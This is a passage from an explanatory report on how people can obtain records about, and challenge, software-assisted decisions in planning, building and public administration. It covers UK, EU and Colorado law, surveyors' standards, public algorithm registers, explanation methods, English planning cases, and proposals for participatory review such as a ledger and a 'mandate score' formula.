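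The UK loosened its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person affected, let her comment, and give her a way to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These safeguards apply when no human has had "meaningful involvement". They might therefore apply if a planning officer accepts PlanAssist's recommendation without reading the file, but not if she studies the file first. Where they do apply, the homeowner who made the application would have a stronger claim than the neighbour.

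A simpler option for the neighbour is to ask the council for a copy of her own personal data, which probably includes her letter and any summary of it that the tool wrote. She could then check whether the summary left out the bathroom without seeing the rest of the log.

Environmental information law is better suited to street design. In the UK and the EU, anyone can ask a public authority for information it holds about plans that affect land or the wider environment, without showing that the plans affect them personally. The authority can refuse on grounds such as commercial confidentiality, but only if the reasons for secrecy outweigh the public interest in disclosure. A resident could use this right to request an optimiser's weights, but it won't help her if only the vendor has them and the contract gives the council no claim to them.

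### Colorado keeps the explanation and drops the prevention

Colorado passed a broad law on AI in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

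DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the state dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, Colorado also moved away from requirements for risk management and impact assessments, which businesses had criticised. Only an agency could have enforced these duties, but they might still have exposed some problems before anyone was harmed. Most of what remains applies only after a decision has gone against someone.

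The organisation must then explain within 30 days, in plain language, what it decided and what role the software played. The person can ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. She can have factual errors corrected, but not a score or a prediction. She can also request a human review, which the organisation must provide where "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must consider the available original evidence, and must not simply default to the software's output. A council could use the same definition of human review for its own appeals.

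Colorado requires organisations to keep records for at least three years, far longer than the EU's minimum for logs. Organisations can withhold trade secrets from the person affected by a decision if they tell her so. Unlike the Court of Justice, Colorado's legislature did not provide for a judge or regulator to weigh her interest in seeing the information against the organisation's interest in secrecy in each case.

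Only the attorney general can enforce these entitlements. An organisation that breaks the rules will usually have 60 days to correct the violation before the attorney general can sue. For the first financial year, the legislature gave the state's legal department $46,190 for this work, enough for an estimated 0.4 of a full-time employee. People whose requests go unanswered may therefore wait a long time for help, although they keep any right to sue under other laws, such as anti-discrimination laws.

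The act covers tools that process personal data to help make decisions about individuals in seven areas, including jobs, school enrolment, health care and renting or buying a home. It excludes routine scheduling. The act gives rejected applicants a right to an explanation when a landlord uses software to choose a tenant for a flat, but it gives the tenant no such right when an architect uses software to decide how much sun the flat gets.

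### Surveyors' files and the golden thread

Rules for the building professions relate more closely to design decisions. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), a professional body that regulates its members worldwide, has had a mandatory standard on AI since 9 March 2026. It applies when an AI system's output materially affects a surveyor's service. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) requires firms to keep a register that lists each system, its purpose, when they first used it and when they will next review it.

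Before buying a system, a firm must ask the supplier in writing about the training data, including its accuracy, its diversity and any known gaps. If the supplier doesn't answer fully, the firm must identify the resulting risks and record them in a risk register, which its staff must update at least quarterly. Under this rule, a firm could still buy software that depends on an undocumented image model, but it couldn't later claim that it had never noticed the missing information.

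The surveyor must also decide in writing whether an output is reliable enough for its purpose. The decision records the assumptions made, any concerns and the reasons for them, and whether anything could reduce those concerns. A named, qualified surveyor has to prepare or supervise it and accept responsibility for using the output. Suppose a surveyor uses AI to estimate how much light the housing association's new blocks will take from the courtyard next door. The decision might record that the software took the height of the neighbour's building from an old survey. The neighbour could easily check that height if she knew about it. But firms can check random samples when there are large numbers of automated outputs, so there may be no written decision about the neighbour's courtyard.

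The standard gives access mainly to clients. A firm must tell them in advance when it will use AI, how they can contest its use or seek redress, and whether they can opt out. On request, the firm must also give them information about the system and its own decisions about reliability, so that they can challenge the outcome. The client in this case is the housing association, which wants to build. The neighbour could report a careless surveyor to RICS, but Pullinger and Rowlands don't set out a procedure for her to challenge the estimate itself.

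Residents of tall buildings in England have stronger rights to safety records. After a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017, a review by the engineer Judith Hackitt recommended a "golden thread", a digital record of how a building was designed, built and managed. The Building Safety Act 2022 put this into law for residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. During construction, the record includes a log of changes to the approved plans and the reasons for them. Once the building is finished, the people responsible for its safety must keep it up to date.

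Residents can request safety information from them, use a formal complaints procedure, and take unresolved complaints to the Building Safety Regulator, which has legal powers over the building. The golden thread therefore lets someone outside the organisation read part of the design record, and there is a regulator who can act. But it covers only the spread of fire and structural failure. A tenant on the ninth floor could ask how the fire doors protect her, but not why an optimiser left her living room without sun. The neighbour in the shaded courtyard can't use the procedure because she doesn't live in the building.

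| Record | Who keeps it | Who else can read it | What an affected person can invoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act documentation and logs | Developer; the system's user also keeps logs | Regulators | An explanation, for most uses on the high-risk list |
| Personal data and the logic of an automated decision | Organisation responsible for the data | The person concerned; regulators and courts | Access, human intervention and a challenge, in court if necessary |
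| Colorado decision records | Developer and the system's user | Attorney general; the person gets a description | Correction and review, but no lawsuit under the act |
| Surveyors' registers and reliability decisions | Surveying firm | RICS; clients get information on request | A report to RICS |
| Golden thread | Those responsible for the building | Regulator; residents can request some of it | A complaint, then the regulator |

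### Registers that anyone can read

Public registers of algorithms avoid the problem of access because anyone can read them. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to have one. Central government departments in the UK must publish the algorithmic tool records described earlier, but local councils don't have to. Canada released a register for its federal government in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it.

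The systems belong to 42 of more than 200 federal organisations, and about 86% are intended for government employees. An entry usually describes what the system does, who developed it, what data it uses and what results the agency expects. About a quarter of the entries don't specify the data. Few explain how staff learn to use the system or what they should do when its output looks doubtful. For example, the border agency's name-matching tool uses 28 banks of personal data and flags travellers for attention. Its entry gives almost no information about how officers review those flags, so a traveller can't tell whether officers must act on them.

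Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". The fields they list do not include a way to challenge a decision. They also found no entry under the name Chinook, a visa-processing tool that had already attracted public criticism. In a separate count they cite, only 4% of 303 automated tools had a published government assessment. Some of the others may not have needed one, so the figure doesn't measure how often agencies broke the rules.

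The researchers studied the register, not the agencies' daily work, so an agency might have a good appeals procedure that its entry fails to mention. But an unmentioned procedure is of little use to someone who has only the register.

Gaikwad and colleagues compared the different rules that apply to the same AI systems. They interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, which advises the state, and analysed 49 documents from 19 states. By early September 2026, North Carolina's agencies had to inventory, monitor and audit their AI systems. An order from the governor had also created oversight teams and provided for public review of high-risk uses.

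Ways to challenge or correct the state's use of AI were still only recommendations. A state plan published in July proposed a public feedback mechanism by December 2026, disclosure of AI in benefits decisions by March 2027, and, by the end of 2027, staff in each cabinet agency to handle concerns. None of these alone would give anyone an enforceable right. A person refused public assistance can still appeal under ordinary law and see her case file, but she has little reason to ask about software if nobody has told her it was involved.

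Under one AI-specific remedy that was already in force, people who appear in realistic AI-generated sexual images can sue whoever is responsible and ask a court to order the images destroyed. Gaikwad and colleagues found that remedies were most specific when an individual was the offender and least specific when a government agency was responsible. If that pattern holds elsewhere, people affected by design decisions will probably have less specific remedies, because a poor street layout rarely has one person clearly to blame and may harm a thousand people slightly.

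The finding about North Carolina is much stronger than any comparison with other states, because 31 of the documents came from there and only one came from each of the other 18 states. The interviews also left out the residents who live with these systems. One council member said that "there were no community voices, no activists" in the discussion about where to build data centres.

### The case for starting with visibility

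Starting with inventories may still be sensible, because a governor can order agencies to list their systems, while a right to sue normally needs a new law. Two North Carolina bills with enforcement provisions have been in committee since 2025. An office that already files reports can also add an inventory to its work, but a complaints body needs its own staff and legal authority. One council member said the state had paced some commitments because the people carrying them out were already overstretched.

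A list of systems also makes later challenges easier, since a complaint has to name the system it is about. Das and colleagues noticed that Chinook was missing from Canada's register only because they had a register to search. A duty on the agency can also protect people who never complain, for instance if an internal audit finds the missed kerb before the borough ranks its streets.

Inventories have also lasted. US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since December 2020. A 2024 memorandum added requirements for notice, a way to opt out, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the inventories, human oversight and appeals, but removed the opt-out and the notice that might prompt people to appeal. A right in legislation is harder to remove than one in a memorandum, though the EU's postponements show that it can take years to take effect.

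Gaikwad and colleagues use "legitimacy before protection" to describe the risk that a government stops at the inventory. The public may start to trust the state's use of AI before anyone can challenge it, and legislators may conclude that the problem is under control. The researchers haven't shown that this has happened, but they propose a way to find out. If the feedback mechanism due in December 2026 includes a named office that can act on concerns, and matching bills advance in 2027, North Carolina will have been building its protections in stages. The worry will have been justified if officials instead cite the inventories as a reason to wait.

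Gaikwad and colleagues also recommend that each inventory entry list the affected groups and how to appeal. A borough that ranks its streets for rebuilding could publish the ranking in the inventory, with the name of the office that hears objections and the date of the council's vote. The wheelchair user could then object while the list could still be changed.

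## What a person needs from the record to get a decision overturned

Suppose the borough publishes its list of streets in good time, and the wheelchair user objects and gets the audit trail for her corner. She now has to show that something in it is wrong, a task that most research on explaining algorithms was not meant for.

### Recourse and contesting

Recourse tells a rejected loan applicant what to change to get a different result next time, such as paying off £2,000 of debt. An applicant who asks for recourse accepts that the decision was sound. If she contests the refusal instead, she argues that the bank should have approved her as she was, so she looks for a mistake in the decision, which the bank may not want her to find. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call recourse forward-looking and contesting backward-looking.

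One explanation will rarely help a loan applicant with both recourse and contesting the decision. Advice on recourse has to concern things she can change, such as her debt, but her best grounds for contesting may be things she can't, such as her age or ethnicity, because the bank should not have used them.

### Why an ordinary explanation is weak evidence

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define what it means for a decision to be wrong. They distinguish three decisions about the same applicant:

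- The normatively correct decision is to approve her if she would in fact repay.
- The epistemically correct decision is to approve her if p(x) > τ. Here x stands for her true details, p(x) is the real probability that someone with those details repays, and τ is the lowest probability the bank accepts.
- The actual decision is to approve her if p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ stands for the details on file and p̂ is the model's estimate.

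A refusal is normatively contestable if it differs from the first of these and epistemically contestable if it differs from the second. Suppose the bank requires an 80% chance of repayment, and 90% of people with her true details repay. The bank has recorded only half her income, so the model puts her chance at 60% and the bank refuses. That refusal is epistemically contestable, even if she would later have lost her job and defaulted.

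Common explanation methods can't establish either kind of error. One method produces a counterfactual, a similar case in which the model would have decided differently. In an example adapted slightly from the paper, each applicant has a score between 0 and 1 that equals her real chance of repaying, and the bank wants to approve everyone above 0.5. Its faulty model approves scores between 0.25 and 0.75 and refuses the rest. An applicant with a score of 0.20 learns that she would have got the loan with a score of 0.26, and she objects that such a small difference shouldn't matter. The bank was right to refuse her, though, and the error she has found is the approval at 0.26, since only 26% of applicants with that score repay.

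Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other methods. LIME estimates how each detail raises or lowers the model's output in similar cases, and Anchors searches for a few details that almost always fix the result. If either method's explanation conflicts with common sense, and common sense is right, the model has made an error somewhere near the applicant's case. With LIME, the error may be only in the estimated probabilities, and every nearby decision may still be correct. Most models make errors somewhere, so the bank has little reason to reverse this refusal.

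The wheelchair user could have the same problem. She might learn that her corner would have scored 40 instead of 70 if the camera had stood two metres to the left. That is a good reason to distrust the scores, but 70 could still be right, so she would do better to measure the kerb.

### Three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade an institution to reverse a decision by its own standards. One is predictive multiplicity, the disagreement between equally good models mentioned earlier. Suppose the bank trains 100 models that perform equally well and differ only in choices such as the random seed. Seventy would refuse the applicant and thirty would approve her. If refusal is correct, 30% of the models are wrong about her, and if approval is correct, 70% are. Either way:

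chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of the two shares = 30%

The bank can reasonably reply that most of its models refused her. The 30% is the chance that a model picked at random would have approved her, not the probability that this refusal was wrong. An even split would be much more persuasive, because the refusal would then have depended on little more than the seed. But it would still be a better argument for having a person review the case than for approving the loan.

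Wrong input values are stronger evidence. If the applicant proves her real income and the bank's own model approves her with that figure, the bank can defend the refusal only by doubting its model. To show this, she needs to see the data on file and be able to run the model with corrected values. Huang and Grote agree that checking the file directly works better than a counterfactual. In their example, a bank refuses a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would expose the error only if it happened to mention the ratio, while the applicant would notice the error at once in her file.

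The third kind is a fact missing from the model's input. If software flags a student's essay as cheating, she might produce handwritten notes and a version history. The software may have analysed the final text well, but it had no access to the drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues rely on the principle that a decision should take account of all available evidence. They prove that, if the predictions make the best use of the data, adding information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, no model can calculate how much the drafts should count, so the student has to persuade a person.

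### Enough for a review, or enough for a reversal

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to warrant a review, and the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. They use the triggering standard in their definition of contestability, which seems sensible for a resident without a lawyer or a statistician. She can reasonably be expected to show that the photograph missed her kerb, but not to recalculate the whole ranking.

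Even a trigger can be hard to find if the institution chooses which explanation to give, because it can pick a harmless one. Huang and Grote would let people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The limit protects privacy and trade secrets, but it can also leave discrimination undetected. For example, a hiring model might reject a woman from an ethnic minority and still reject her if she were white, or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Only a question that changes both characteristics would reveal this, and with ten such characteristics there are 1,023 combinations to try.

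English courts apply a similar pair of standards to planning decisions. A claimant must first show an arguable case to get a judge's permission to proceed, then prove at a full hearing that the decision was unlawful. Evidence that looks suspicious may not be enough. On the Isle of Wight, a planning officer showed the applicant a draft of her report and put the applicant's comments into the final version. The court dismissed a challenge to this in July, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *High Court gives guidance on sharing draft Officer Reports in planning applications* (2026).

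Even when a claimant proves an error, the court must normally leave the decision in place if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without it. If the court quashes a planning permission, the application usually goes back to the council, which may approve it again.

### What replaces the right answer in a design

A street layout, unlike a loan decision, has no true answer to compare it with, so nobody can show that it is normatively incorrect in Freiesleben and colleagues' sense. A challenger can still contest it on the facts, the rules or the owner's own scoring method. The table lists four such grounds.

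| Ground | What the challenger needs | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong site survey | The value on file, a better measurement, and a rerun using it | The rerun picks the same design |
| Breached constraint | The limit, its source, and the design's dimensions | Officials may weigh the limit against other benefits |
| Relevant matter ignored | Proof that it was relevant, and no sign that anyone assessed it | The outcome would very probably have been the same |
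| Equally good alternative with a fairer burden | Another design, its score under the owner's formula, and who would bear its burdens | The owner has another good reason for its choice |

A dispute about a park in north London shows how much can depend on a survey. The football club Tottenham Hotspur wanted to build a training centre for women and girls on a former golf course. New developments in England generally have to increase the value of wildlife habitats by at least 10%, which developers calculate with a standard government metric. The metric turns somebody's classification of the land into a score, though it does not use AI. According to Kerr (2026), in *Guardians of Whitewebbs Park CIC v London Borough of Enfield*, the club's ecologist calculated a rise from 189.03 to 240.23 units, or 27%. The council's own ecology adviser, Giles Sutton, objected that the starting figure lacked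 clear maps and reasons. A higher starting figure would make the gain smaller; with 202 units and the same final value, for instance, it would be 19%.

Sutton thought a figure near 19% was more plausible, according to Solicitors Journal's *Guardians of Whitewebbs Park v Enfield*. A gain of that size would still have met the legal minimum, but the club had used the larger gain to help justify building on protected Green Belt land. The council then commissioned a second review, which the club paid for. The review endorsed the club's figures without mentioning Sutton's concerns, and nobody showed it to him. The High Court quashed the permission in July 2026.

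The judge had to reconstruct much of this from emails with the writers' names and organisations blacked out. There was no record of a meeting called to discuss the disputed figures, so he had to infer what happened there. A dated log of each version of the calculation, with the objections to it, would have made this much easier.

A breached constraint is the simplest ground for overturning a decision when the rule is strict, as with a corridor narrower than the building code allows. Planning policies are often less strict. Burges Salmon's *key july judgments from the planning court* describes an inspector's decision on up to 250 homes near Faversham. The inspector found that the developer should have looked for sites with a lower flood risk, as national policy required, but he approved the scheme because the homes could be made safe and the area needed housing. The town council then challenged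 his decision in the High Court.

In another case from July 2026, officials ignored a relevant matter when Hackney council approved a rear and roof extension. Their report mentioned the 45-degree rule, under which planners draw a line at 45 degrees from a neighbour's window, and an extension that crosses it may block too much light. Solicitors Journal's *R (Manby) v Hackney* reports that the officers never applied the rule to the home of the neighbour who had objected, and the court quashed the permission. The council's lawyer had called the rule just one tool in the box, but the judge replied that "the tool has to be taken out of the box" before anyone can tell whether it is useful, according to Tughans' *45 Degrees of separation*.

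The judge also refused to assume that the officers had done reasoning they left out of the report, so the council's silence counted against it. Russen (2026), in *Manby v LB Hackney*, notes that the council's policy lists privacy and overlooking as well as daylight, so a neighbour worried about her bathroom might use the same argument. Software could make such omissions harder to spot, because a tool that drafts reports can write a fluent paragraph about the 45-degree rule for every application, whether or not anyone has drawn the line. The neighbour would need the drawing, with the window and the angle marked on it, to check that paragraph.

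The last ground is the closest equivalent to disagreement between models. As with the wastewater plants, if a near-optimal alternative exists, the owner needs a reason other than the score for where the burden falls, although the alternative doesn't prove the chosen design wrong. The challenger has to explain why distributing the burden differently would be fairer.

English law gives this argument limited support, because councils don't normally have to look for alternatives to an acceptable scheme. There are exceptions. In 2021 the High Court quashed consent for a road tunnel near Stonehenge, partly because the transport secretary had not compared it with less damaging options such as a longer tunnel. The government approved the same scheme again two years later, and a new government cancelled it in 2024 to save money.

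### The misleading report on 132 flats

The High Court case of Old Chiswick Protection Society against Hounslow council shows how a challenger can use the record to win under existing law. A developer wanted to replace an empty five-storey office building in west London. In 2023 the council refused a scheme with 104 flats and some offices, partly because it thought its living conditions would be unacceptable. A government planning inspector disagreed and allowed that scheme on appeal. The developer then applied to build 132 flats, and the council's planning committee approved them in August 2025.

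The officers' report compared the new scheme with the earlier one, which the developer was still entitled to build. It described the earlier scheme as deficient in some respects, although the inspector had found that it was not. The society argued that this made the new scheme's 132 flats look better than they should have, because the committee compared them with a supposedly poor scheme instead of asking whether they improved on an acceptable one.

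The council replied that the committee knew about the inspector's decision and could reasonably prefer the new scheme without disagreeing with him. The judge, Emma Kelly, rejected this after applying an established test, which asks whether the committee's decision necessarily meant disagreeing with a critical part of the inspector's. She found that it did and that the committee had proceeded on a false premise, and she quashed the permission, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court quashes planning permission for 132-flat scheme over misleading officers’ report* in September 2026.

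The article doesn't mention AI, and PlanAssist can't have been involved, because its trials began nine months after the committee's vote. But the court considered the information the report gave the committee, and that test would work equally well for a report drafted by software. PlanAssist's summary of earlier decisions could mislead in the same way if it left out an inspector's finding.

The society's crucial evidence was two contradictory documents, the inspector's decision and the officers' report, so it didn't need a detailed log of how the officers had reached their view. In Enfield, the dispute between the experts was recorded in emails and background papers, and the claimants complained, among other things, that the council had not disclosed two of those papers. A detailed audit trail is most useful in cases like Enfield's, where the final report looks sound and the problem is how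 officials produced it.

### When the dispute is about goals

A challenger can't use any of these grounds to prove that the owner chose the wrong goals. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set such disputes aside. A challenger can use their method to hold a school to its own rule against cheating, but not to show whether the school should punish students for using AI. Huang and Grote also separate the question of whether an institution should use a model at all from contesting one of its decisions.

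In the housing association's choice between layout A, with more homes, and layout C, with more sun, the neighbour and the board could agree on every entry in the log and still disagree about which layout is better. More detailed records would not settle the disagreement, because neither side is wrong about the facts.

The log can still reveal faults in how the board chose its goals. An analyst may have set the weight without the board's approval, or changed it after seeing which layout won. The weight may also contradict the association's published policy on daylight. Each would be a good reason to make the board decide again, but the board could then adopt the same weight properly. Some arguments about goals turn out to be about facts. If the board gave homes a high weight because it thought 400 families were waiting, and the real number is 150, correcting the figure may change its mind.

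Otherwise, people have to settle disputes about goals by negotiating or voting. Control of Enfield council changed at the local elections in May 2026, and the council then stopped defending the permission for the training centre. The council's change of position alone didn't cancel the permission. The club continued to defend it, and the claimants still had to prove a legal error.

### Designing a system that people can challenge

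People would have an easier time if the builders of a system planned for challenges from the start. Kars Alfrink and colleagues at Delft University of Technology reviewed academic work on this and combined it into a framework for "contestable AI". It lists five features that a system should have:

- safeguards that limit what it can do without a person
- controls that let staff, and sometimes the people affected, correct its inputs or outputs
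- explanations that also justify the decision
- a way to request human review, by someone with the power to change the result
- tools that let outsiders inspect the system as a whole.

The framework also lists six practices for the organisation. It should assess possible harms before building the system, and let people with opposing views argue about the data and the model during development. It should test the system before launch, monitor it afterwards, teach users about its limits and allow independent oversight. For the borough, this could mean letting residents add a kerb measurement to a street's file, and checking every few months whether successful objections have anything in common.

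Alfrink, Keller and colleagues later tested whether practising designers could use these ideas. For *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (2024), they turned the features into an infographic and held five workshops with 18 designers at Dutch agencies. The designers had to improve a system that Amsterdam had planned to use against illegal holiday lets. It would have given each reported home a risk score, and an official would then have decided whether to investigate.

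Of the designers' ten concepts, seven included a way to request human intervention and six included explanations. But most of the explanations covered only the data and procedure behind a decision, not its justification. A person accused of illegal letting could learn that her score was high without learning why the city thought a high score justified a visit. Two concepts would have sent every resident an annual assessment with a provisional risk score, greatly extending the surveillance that people might want to contest.

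Only two of the ten concepts included any monitoring of objections for patterns, and in both it was partial. This is a serious gap because, without such monitoring, a successful objection may help only the person who made it. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that a credible review needs remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules". If the borough lowers the wheelchair user's kerb but keeps using photographs that miss kerbs, people on other streets will have to find the same error themselves.

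The workshops are limited evidence. The designers spent less than an hour sketching, nobody built the concepts, and no one accused of illegal letting took part. The workshops tested whether designers understood the framework, and the designers often did not use it as the researchers intended. Whether the framework would help anyone overturn a decision remains untested.

### Who can challenge, how soon and at what cost

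In England, only the applicant can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate. If the council refuses the loft conversion, the homeowner can ask an inspector to decide the application again on its merits. If the council approves it, the neighbour's main legal option is judicial review, in which a court considers only whether the decision was lawful. She needs a "sufficient interest", which is seldom a problem for someone living next door. Local groups can qualify too, and the claimants in the cases above included a preservation society and a community company.

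Time is a bigger obstacle. She normally has six weeks from the grant of permission to file her claim. A council can take 20 working days, or about four weeks, to answer a request for environmental information. If she asks for an optimiser's settings on the day of the decision, she may have only two weeks after they arrive to find an error, hire a lawyer and write the claim. If the council publishes the settings with the application, she can raise any error she finds before the vote.

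The case itself can take much longer. The rulings on Enfield and Hounslow came about a year after the councils had granted permission.

The loser usually pays the winner's legal costs as well as its own. In environmental cases, a losing claimant normally has to pay the other side no more than £5,000 as an individual or £10,000 as an organisation. Courts can change these limits, and arguments about them can be intrusive. *Planning High Court 2025 Session 2*, a set of slides on recent cases, quotes a judge who was uneasy that a government agency had closely examined a wildlife charity's accounts and fundraising. The slides also report that the international treaty behind the limits covers only breaches of environmental law. A challenge to a school timetable could easily fall outside it.

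Few people appeal even when it costs much less. KFF, a US health research organisation, studied refusals by Medicare Advantage plans, which provide private health insurance mainly to older Americans. In 2023, patients and doctors appealed about 12% of refusals to approve treatment in advance, and insurers wholly or partly reversed about 82% of the refusals they reconsidered. Many patients who didn't appeal might well have won, although the 82% figure can't be applied to all refusals because people probably appealed the strongest cases.

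Comparable figures for buildings and streets are hard to find. Residents may have even less reason to challenge a design, because the harm to each of them is often small. If a badly planned junction delays 1,000 people by two minutes a day, they lose more than 33 hours a day in total, but perhaps none of them will think it worth risking £5,000 to get the junction changed.

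## How review by affected people is organised, and who takes part

A thousand people who each lose two minutes a day at a bad junction may never take the council to court, but some of them would probably fill in a short form if they knew that somebody would combine the forms and had to act on the result. This is one attraction of participatory review. It needs a procedure that connects what people say to a change, and people willing to give up their time.

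Mushkani, who wrote the Montréal thesis, has made two detailed proposals for such a procedure. The Participation Ledger tracks what happens to each contribution. Collective recourse sets a threshold at which a group's complaints oblige a city to respond.

### One wheelchair complaint in the Participation Ledger

The ledger is a database of linked entries. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* illustrates it with an imagined workshop where residents use an image generator to picture a waterfront promenade. They notice that the pictures leave out any continuous path for a wheelchair. In many consultations this remark would become half a line in the minutes, but here it leads to a series of entries:

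1. The facilitator records a contribution, which includes the prompt, a short account of the problem, how others may reuse it, and what the participants received for their time.
2. The engineers who maintain the tool record a change. They have rewritten the shared prompt template and added a rule that pictures must show ramps and a continuous path.
3. They link the change to a test, made up of a fixed set of prompts and a scoring guide that the participants wrote.
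4. An evaluator runs the test on version 1 of the model. It passes, and the city starts using the tool.
5. Version 2 later fails the same test. The facilitator, acting as a "steward" for the participants, issues a voucher that pauses image generation until the engineers fix the problem and the tool passes again.
6. The people who contributed the test receive a credit, without having to reveal their names.

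The fifth step is the most valuable because software changes after a consultation ends. A vendor may replace a model several times in a year, and residents can't hold a new workshop each time to check that its pictures still include the ramps. The test can be rerun on each new model to check for the problem they reported, although people may still have to score the pictures.

The voucher works only where an organisation has agreed to obey it. A city can hold back a new version of its own consultation tool, but it can't make the developer of the underlying model do anything. Mushkani therefore suggests a contract clause that requires the supplier to deliver an up-to-date ledger with every release. The city has to ask for this clause before it signs, as it does for access to a vendor's logs.

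The ledger, like the remedies in the thesis, applies to the software rather than the design, so the city could still build the promenade with steps. Requiring ramps in every picture might even hide the problem, because residents would see an accessible promenade that no engineer had drawn. The process would also need to link a wheelchair user's complaint to the construction drawings.

Engineers could also record a change and link it only to the contributions that suit them. Mushkani would let stewards co-sign changes, or block the release of any change without a linked test. A tamper-evident log would show if somebody deleted a complaint, but not if the facilitator never entered it. Participants could guard against this by keeping their own numbered list of concerns and comparing it with the ledger a month later.

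### What four projects wrote down

To find out what participatory projects already record, Mushkani checked the public documents of four urban AI projects for five kinds of information the ledger would require. "Partly" means that the documents mention a subject but omit details an auditor would need.

| Project | Recruitment | People's roles | Consent and privacy | Payment | Links from contributions to changes |
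|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIVS and the related Mid-Space | Yes | Partly | Partly | Not stated | Partly |
| EVADIA+, which turns consultation comments into planning indicators | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not stated | Not stated |
| Street Review and the related AI-EDI-Space | Yes | Partly | Partly | Not stated | Partly |
| WeDesign+, which residents use to generate street images | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |

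None of the four fully reported which contributions led to which changes. From a typical document, residents could learn that their ratings trained a model, but one who asked for better lighting couldn't find out whether her request changed anything. Only one project reported its terms of payment.

Mushkani helped run most of these projects, so he had no obvious reason to make them look bad. But he relied on documents alone, and a project may have paid people without recording it. Four related projects can't show how common the gap is elsewhere, but if researchers who specialise in participation leave this gap, a busy planning office probably will too.

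The ledger has not been tested in a live public system. Mushkani has checked that sample entries fit its format. As a next test, he proposes giving an independent reviewer a limited time to trace a contribution to the change it caused. He also plans to interview procurement staff, community stewards and engineers about which entries they could realistically keep.

### When a group's complaints require a response

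The ledger records a complaint however few people share it. A city with 500 complaints and two engineers also needs a way to decide which ones it must fix. Mushkani (2025), in *Collective Recourse for Generative Urban Visualizations*, proposes that residents file "visual bug reports" about generated images, and that the city calculate a score for each recurring problem:

M = s × (1 − exp(−n/τ)) × r × q

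- M is the "mandate score". If it reaches a threshold, the city has to act.
- s is the severity of the harm, from 0 to 1.
- n is the number of different people who reported it.
- τ controls how quickly additional reporters stop making a difference.
- r is the representativeness of the reporters, from 0 to 1, for example how closely their ages and neighbourhoods match those of the population.
- q is the quality of their evidence, from 0 to 1.

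The term exp(−n/τ) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the bracketed part of the formula rises towards 1. If τ is 10, the first 20 reporters raise it to 0.865, and the next 180 add only 0.135. The table compares three invented reports with τ = 10, s = 0.8 and q = 0.7.

| Who reported the problem | n | 1 − exp(−n/τ) | r | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small, mixed group | 20 | 0.865 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
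| A large, one-sided group | 200 | 1.000 | 0.15 | 0.084 |
| Three neighbours | 3 | 0.259 | 0.60 | 0.087 |

With a threshold of 0.12, one of the settings Mushkani tests, only the first group gets a response. The neighbours would pass if they found two more people like themselves. The large group could never pass by recruiting more of the same people, because r must be at least 0.21 at this severity and quality of evidence. The formula is designed to stop a well-organised lobby from winning by numbers alone.

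But r depends on which population the city compares the reporters with. Suppose all 200 are wheelchair users. Their r might be only 0.15 because they differ so much from the borough's overall population. If the city compared them with the borough's other wheelchair users instead, r might be 0.9, and the same complaint's score would rise from 0.084 to 0.50. Like the ends of the scales in the housing association's formula, the comparison group looks like a technical detail but can decide the result.

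In Mushkani's plan, a team from the city, the vendor and community groups receives and sorts the reports, and rotating juries of citizens audit representativeness. If that team also chose the comparison group for each report, the organisations that pay for repairs would help decide whether they owed a repair. The city could reduce this risk by publishing a comparison group for each type of harm before any reports arrive, and by letting reporters appeal to the jury.

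Letting public opinion decide who takes part might not help the people planners seldom hear from. De Benedictis-Kessner, Einstein and Palmer surveyed 13,619 people in 57 cities about housing politics and found that respondents preferred officials to hear from homeowners and longtime residents. Telling respondents about unequal participation made them only slightly more willing to have officials hear from a renter.

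Mushkani tested the formula on 240 synthetic reports. His simulator gave each one a hidden label for whether it reflected a "true need". At the 0.12 threshold, the formula selected 126 reports, of which 117 had the label (93% precision), and missed 39 others that had it (75% recall). These figures measure how well the formula agrees with the simulator. In a real city, people would argue about the label, since a planner may see a missing ramp as a flaw in one picture while a wheelchair user sees it as a sign of what the city will build.

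A higher representativeness value (r) can only raise a report's score, so recall could not have fallen when Mushkani raised r by 0.05. The rise in recall to 81%, with precision falling only to 91%, is therefore also less impressive than it sounds.

The simulation also compared repairs. Adding protective wording to prompts took about two days, but the problem came back in 38% of cases, compared with 17.5% after editing the training data, which took about two weeks. Quick repairs plausibly last less well, but a pilot with real reports would be needed to measure the difference. A jury with an external examiner evaluated Mushkani's thesis, which covers related work, but a field trial by another team would test both proposals more strongly.

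### Who speaks at planning meetings

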